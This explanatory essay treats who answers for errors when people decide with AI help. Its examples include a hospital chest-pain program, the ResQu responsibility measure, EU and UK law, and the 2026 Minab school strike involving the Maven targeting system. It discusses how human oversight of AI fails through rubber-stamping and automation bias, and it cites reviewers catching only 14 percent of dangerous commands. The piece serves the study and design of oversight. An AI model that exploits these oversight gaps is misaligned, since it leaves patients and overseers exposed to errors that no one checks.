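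People don't seem to have this blind spot. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught missing information about as often as wrong statements, though they caught only a quarter to a third of either. The hospital could make better use of this ability by giving reviewers the patient's record before the AI's summary and having them write down what the summary should mention. A reviewer who has written down the 14-hour flight is more likely to notice that the summary leaves it out.

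## Deciding who answers for the decision

Even careful reviewers miss some errors, and the hospital must then answer to somebody for them. Suppose a 52-year-old man comes to the emergency department with chest pain after a long flight. The doctor first wants to admit him, but the program recommends sending him home, with 90 percent confidence. The doctor has two minutes per patient that night and accepts the recommendation. The man has a blood clot in his lung. He collapses two days later and survives with permanent damage.

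The log shows that an update three weeks earlier had stopped the program from reading travel history. The manufacturer mentioned the change in its release notes. A hospital manager installed the update without testing it and had also refused the doctors' request for more night staff.

### Four kinds of responsibility

People who ask who was responsible may want to know four different things.

| Kind | Question | Answer in this case |
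|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Whose actions changed the outcome? | The manufacturer, the manager and the doctor, since the man would probably have stayed in hospital if any of them had acted differently |
| Blame | Who fell short of what others could fairly expect? | Mainly the manager |
| Legal liability | Who has to pay? | Probably the hospital, as the doctor's employer, and perhaps the manufacturer |
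| Duty to explain | Who owes the man an account? | The chief physician, who introduced the program |

The doctor helped cause the harm but deserves little of the blame. The chief physician, who did nothing that night, still has to face the patient.

Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, explains that arguments about accountability often go wrong because the word has more than one sense. It can mean looking back at a harm to ask who caused it and who deserves blame, or it can mean that someone who has delegated a task can demand a report on it. The World Bank is very accountable to the governments that authorise it and much less so to the people its decisions affect. Likewise, the manager could have met every target the hospital's board had set without ever answering to a patient.

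Philosophers disagree about whether a person can be accountable for a harm, in the sense of having to explain it, without being responsible for it. Lechterman cites Helen Nissenbaum's view that people can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology does, even if they did nothing wrong. This suits a hospital better than the view that accountability requires responsibility, because the patient needs an explanation long before anyone has worked out who was at fault.

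### Whether learning machines leave a gap

In the man's case, there are plenty of people to blame. A harder case would be a program that had learned from thousands of records to underrate clots in one rare kind of patient, a flaw that no reasonable test would have revealed. In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines will produce such cases. We normally hold people responsible only for what they can foresee and control. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully predict what it will do, so there may be nobody we can fairly blame. Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines or accept the gap in responsibility.

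One reply is that people can answer for the choice to use an unpredictable machine. This works well against a hospital that skipped its tests, but less well against one that tested thoroughly, took a reasonable risk and was unlucky. Sven Nyholm (2018) argued that today's machines pursue people's goals under people's supervision, so we should look for the responsible person among the supervisors. Daniel Tigard (2021) argued that there is no responsibility gap, because we can hold someone responsible by demanding answers and correcting behaviour as well as by blaming.

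John Danaher (2022) accepted that responsibility gaps exist and argued that some are welcome. When every option will harm somebody, leaving part of the choice to a machine may spare a person guilt that does no good. This argument is uncomfortable in a hospital, where the same relief could make people careless.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) split the problem into four gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to those affected, no public body that can get an explanation, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent the next harm. This seems the most useful reply, because only the first gap depends on what people could have foreseen. Lechterman finds that accountability needs agreement on who owes an account to whom, for what and by which standard, as well as the ability to give that account. A hospital can arrange both, and decide who will pay compensation,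 before it has harmed anyone. Patients can then get an explanation and compensation even if an error is nobody's fault.

### The person nearest to the accident

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, a human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

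Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. At Three Mile Island, an indicator light suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off and the pilots lost control of an aircraft that they seldom flew by hand at that altitude. Operators made mistakes in both cases, but public accounts focused on those mistakes more than on the design that had made them likely.

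The doctor who sent the man home is in the same danger, because the doctor's name is on the discharge form. The manager's decision about the update is in an email that the patient's lawyer may never see.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised a demand for "meaningful human control", which is meant to rule out this kind of token involvement. Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions in 2018:

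- **Tracking.** The system responds to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing.** At least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

The chest-pain program failed the first condition once it stopped reading travel history, since the hospital treats a long flight as a reason to suspect a clot. It probably failed the second too, because the doctor who accepted responsibility didn't know about the update, and the manager who knew about it didn't know what it meant for patients. A doctor still pressed the button, so having a person in the loop is not enough. It isn't always necessary either, since a pump that automatically stops a drug at a limit set by an informed doctor can meet both conditions with nobody watching.

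Neither condition has a threshold, so both are hard to apply to a program that responds to most of the right reasons most of the time.

### Measuring a person's contribution

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a number. They separate role responsibility, which is the duty an organisation gives someone, from causal responsibility, which is how much that person really affects what happens. For a person who makes the final choice after seeing a system's answer, they define causal responsibility as:

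(H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

X is the person's choice, Y is the system's answer, and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. Entropy is 1 bit for a choice that is equally likely to go either way and 0 for one that is certain. H(X,Y) is the entropy of X and Y together. The top line is the unpredictability that remains in the person's choice once we know the system's answer.

Suppose the program recommends admission for 500 of the 1,000 chest-pain patients. The selective doctor overrides it 90 times, equally often in each direction.

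| | Doctor admits | Doctor sends home |
|---|---|---|
| Program recommends admission | 455 | 45 |
| Program recommends sending home | 45 | 455 |

H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit, and H(X,Y) comes to 1.44 bits. The selective doctor's score is (1.44 − 1) / 1, or 44 percent. The same calculation for other doctors gives:

| Doctor | Differs from the program | Score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
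| Always follows the program | 0 | 0% | 850 |
| Deferential | 25 | 17% | 845 |
| Selective | 90 | 44% | 880 |
| Works without seeing the program | 250 | 81% | 800 |

For the doctor who always follows the program, the program's answer completely determines the choice, so H(X,Y) equals H(Y) and the score is zero. This doctor still signs all 1,000 forms and has full role responsibility for them. Douer and Meyer conclude that policies of keeping people "in the loop" can mislead, because a person may formally have a major role but hardly affect the outcome. The more accurate the system is compared with the person, the more often a sensible person will follow it and the lower the score.

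Douer and Meyer tested the measure with 60 students in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). Each student judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective, while a red or green signal gave an automated system's verdict. The researchers varied how well the student and the system could tell good items from defective ones, and compared each group's measured score with the score of someone who used both the rectangle and the signal perfectly.

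| Student | System | Score with perfect use | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

When the less accurate students had the accurate system, they contributed far more than they should have and would have done better to copy its signal. A hospital that required a minimum score from its doctors could therefore lead them to make mistakes.

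The measure has other limits. A doctor who overrode the program for 90 patients at random would also score 44 percent. The doctor who never sees the program makes every decision alone but scores only 81 percent, because the doctor and the program respond to the same symptoms and the formula counts only the part of the doctor's decisions that can't be predicted from the program's answers. The calculation also assumes that the person and the system don't change over time. Since it gives an average over many cases, it can't be used to decide who was responsible for one man's clot. It is most useful as a warning. If a doctor's score is close to zero, the hospital shouldn't present that doctor's signature as an independent check.

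### Tracing a single error

Other methods start from one bad outcome. Douer and Meyer describe an earlier model that gives each party a responsibility of 1 / (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that party's choice made a difference. Suppose the doctor and the program both miss a clot. If the hospital admits a patient whenever either of them recommends it, each could have got the patient admitted alone, so N is 0 and each scores 1. If the hospital admits only when both recommend it, neither could have done so alone, so N is 1 and each scores one half. The scores therefore depend on the admission rule, which somebody at the hospital chose.

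Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider systems in which the AI decides when it is confident and otherwise passes the case to a person. They first measure the blame for adopting such a system at all:

Blame = the larger of 0 and (error rate of the shared system − error rate of people alone)

The simple division of the chest-pain cases leads to errors for about 14 percent of patients, compared with about 20 percent for the doctor alone, so the blame for adopting it is zero. If the hospital's doctors made errors for only 12 percent of patients, the blame would be two percentage points. Qi and colleagues then reduce the blame if the system saves money or time. Patients may not accept that reduction when the hospital keeps the savings and they suffer from the errors.

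For a particular error, Qi and colleagues ask whether the AI passed the case on and whether a person deciding alone would have made the same mistake. Applied to the 140 errors under the simple division, and assuming that the program's answer doesn't influence the doctor, their rules give:

| Error | Patients | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The program passed the case on and the doctor was wrong | 110 | The doctor |
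| The program decided, and the doctor would have been right | 20 | The AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on |
| The program decided, and the doctor would have been wrong too | 10 | The AI and whoever designed that rule |

The last row looks odd because asking the doctor wouldn't have helped. Qi and colleagues defend it by judging the AI against a standard of good conduct, under which it should always consider asking for help.

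The first row is less convincing. For 70 of those 110 patients, the program had the right answer, but the rule sent the case to a doctor who got it wrong. A better rule would have left some of those cases to the program, but the framework compares the shared system only with people working alone, so it attributes all 70 errors to the doctor. Naming "the AI" as a responsible party also does little for a patient, because a program can't pay compensation. In practice, the manufacturer or the hospital has to take on the program's share of the responsibility.

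In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2025), Stelios Triantafyllou and colleagues instead divide the effect of an early action into the part that works through other parties' reactions and the part that works through the situation itself. One of their tests simulates an AI and a clinician treating sepsis. The method fits a standing partnership better, since the program's advice to send the man home did harm only by changing the doctor's mind. But it needs a good model of what the doctor would have done otherwise. A hospital that records the doctor's first view has direct evidence of this.

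### The law in December 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

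Under the Act's 2024 text, these duties applied from 2 August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses, including the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a hospital has to check the current text of the Act for its deadline. Article 86 will also give people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that harm them.

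Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, with tighter limits when the decision uses health data. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

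On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the exemption that the word "solely" seems to give every decision a person signs. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer for the score, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

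The case concerned credit, and courts have not yet settled how far the ruling applies to medicine. But if a hospital's doctors accept nearly every recommendation its program makes, Article 22 may still apply even though the doctors sign the decisions. In February 2025 the same court ruled, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that providing a formula is not enough.

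*Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025), a review of 58 publications on the AI Act, treats automation as a spectrum, but Article 22 of the GDPR requires courts to decide whether a decision was solely automated. The United Kingdom now defines the term in statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The test matters a great deal to British hospitals because the Act relaxes the general ban on automated decisions but keeps strict limits on those that use health data.

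A doctor who studied each patient, had the power to refuse and happened to agree with the AI every time could score zero on Douer and Meyer's measure, yet was arguably involved in the decisions. A doctor who never looked at the patients could get the same score, but measuring review times and planting errors can help tell the two apart.

EU law on compensation changes on 9 December 2026, when a new Product Liability Directive starts treating software, including AI, as a product. For products that reach the market after that date, an injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume some of this if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer remains fully liable to the patient even if someone else, such as a doctor, contributed to the harm. The man with the clot might therefore claim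 from the manufacturer even though a doctor signed his discharge. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability.

### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to supervise algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require, and that the policies do harm by letting governments adopt flawed or controversial algorithms on the assurance that a person will catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of those who chose the algorithm.

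Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

Johann Laux (2023) starts from much the same evidence but reaches a less drastic conclusion. Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes building distrust of them into institutions, for instance by having others check their work. Defenders of oversight rules can add that review sometimes works very well, as it did for AI-drafted clinical notes, and that without such rules there might be nobody with the authority to stop a bad system.

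These positions are closer than they look. Laux gives good reasons to keep human oversight, but they don't justify counting it as a safeguard before anyone has tested it. Article 14, for example, requires that people can override a system and stay alert to automation bias, but it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. Reviewers might have every control the law requires and still refuse only 14 percent of dangerous commands, as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did. Green's criticism applies most strongly to an organisation that would not have used a program without the promise of human review but has no figures on how well that review works.

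### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other reports give somewhat different figures. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir.

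Press accounts differ on what went wrong. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) relied on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed human analysts for missing changes in satellite images and public information about the school. An internet search could have prevented the strike, and Albergotti thought AI would be unlikely to make this error.

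In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the review's findings. The officials described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on Maven. Databases still listed the site as a military facility, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by about 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it isn't clear why.

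The two accounts are partly compatible. Some people supplied the wrong data, and others assumed that the software would check it. If that is right, nobody was responsible for a check that everyone assumed would happen.

Torpey reports that Palantir told Bloomberg it wasn't responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. After the strike, Palantir added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. This suggests that such a check was feasible, though it doesn't prove that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier.

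The role of Anthropic's model Claude is also disputed. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude is part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing this target. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

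Amodei's first point concerns role responsibility. It leaves open how much the final decision-maker could affect, and the reported conditions give reason to doubt that it was much. Torpey reports that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, which left less time for extra confirmation. The US command for the region had reduced its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such teams reviewed the site before the launch. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that the time for human review was "exceedingly small".

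A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. It found that the US "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in March that he believed Iran had hit the school, and later said that people might never be able to say what happened.

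The Pentagon began an inquiry in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been almost complete for months, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outsiders therefore can't establish what Maven displayed about the site, how long anyone looked at it, whether anyone asked for a comparison with older images or what Claude contributed. Until they can, blaming the AI could shield the commanders who set the pace, and blaming an analyst could shield those who cut the staff. The Pentagon has a duty to explain what happened even before people agree on who is to blame, and so far it has not done so.

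### Assigning responsibility in advance

A hospital can settle most of these questions before the program sees its first patient. It needs a short document with a named person for each duty:

1. **Who sets the division.** The chief physician decides which cases and stages go to the program, and signs the decision together with the test results that support it. Each new version of the program needs a new signature. The manufacturer supplies evidence but doesn't decide.
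2. **Who may override.** The doctor on duty may reject any recommendation, and any nurse may pause an agent. The document states that neither accepting nor rejecting advice is a fault in itself.
3. **Who checks the record.** Someone outside the department, who reports to the hospital's board, examines the log and the outcomes every month. This person can suspend the program without the chief physician's consent.
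4. **Who explains.** A named senior doctor meets the patient or family within a fixed time, perhaps ten working days, and tells them what the program recommended and what the doctor first thought.
5. **Who compensates.** The hospital pays first and then recovers what it can from the manufacturer, so that the patient doesn't have to wait while the two argue.

Each duty has to come with the means to carry it out. Douer and Meyer use the term "responsibility-authority double bind" for a job that makes someone answerable without giving them enough power to act. If the doctor on shift has two minutes per patient, leaving the duty with them would create a moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for errors they had little control over. The hospital can provide more time or move the duty to whoever set the two-minute limit.

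The rules for blame also affect how doctors decide. If the hospital blames doctors only for overrides that go wrong, the selective doctor can avoid blame for all 30 bad overrides by accepting every recommendation, but correct decisions then fall from 880 to 850. If it blames them only for following bad advice, they have a reason to override too often. The hospital should judge both kinds of error by whether the decision was reasonable given what the doctor could see at the time.

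The hospital should check the purchase contract just as carefully. Suppose the man's injury costs €400,000 and the contract caps the manufacturer's liability to the hospital at €50,000. If the hospital pays him in full, it may have to bear the other €350,000 even though the manufacturer's update caused the error. It should negotiate a higher cap or insure the difference. The contract should also require the manufacturer to announce any change in the data the program reads, and to hand over its records after an accident.

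Finally, the hospital can rehearse the man's case on paper, with each named person describing what they would have done and when. This may well reveal a task that nobody is responsible for, such as reading the release notes. The hospital can then assign it before the next update.
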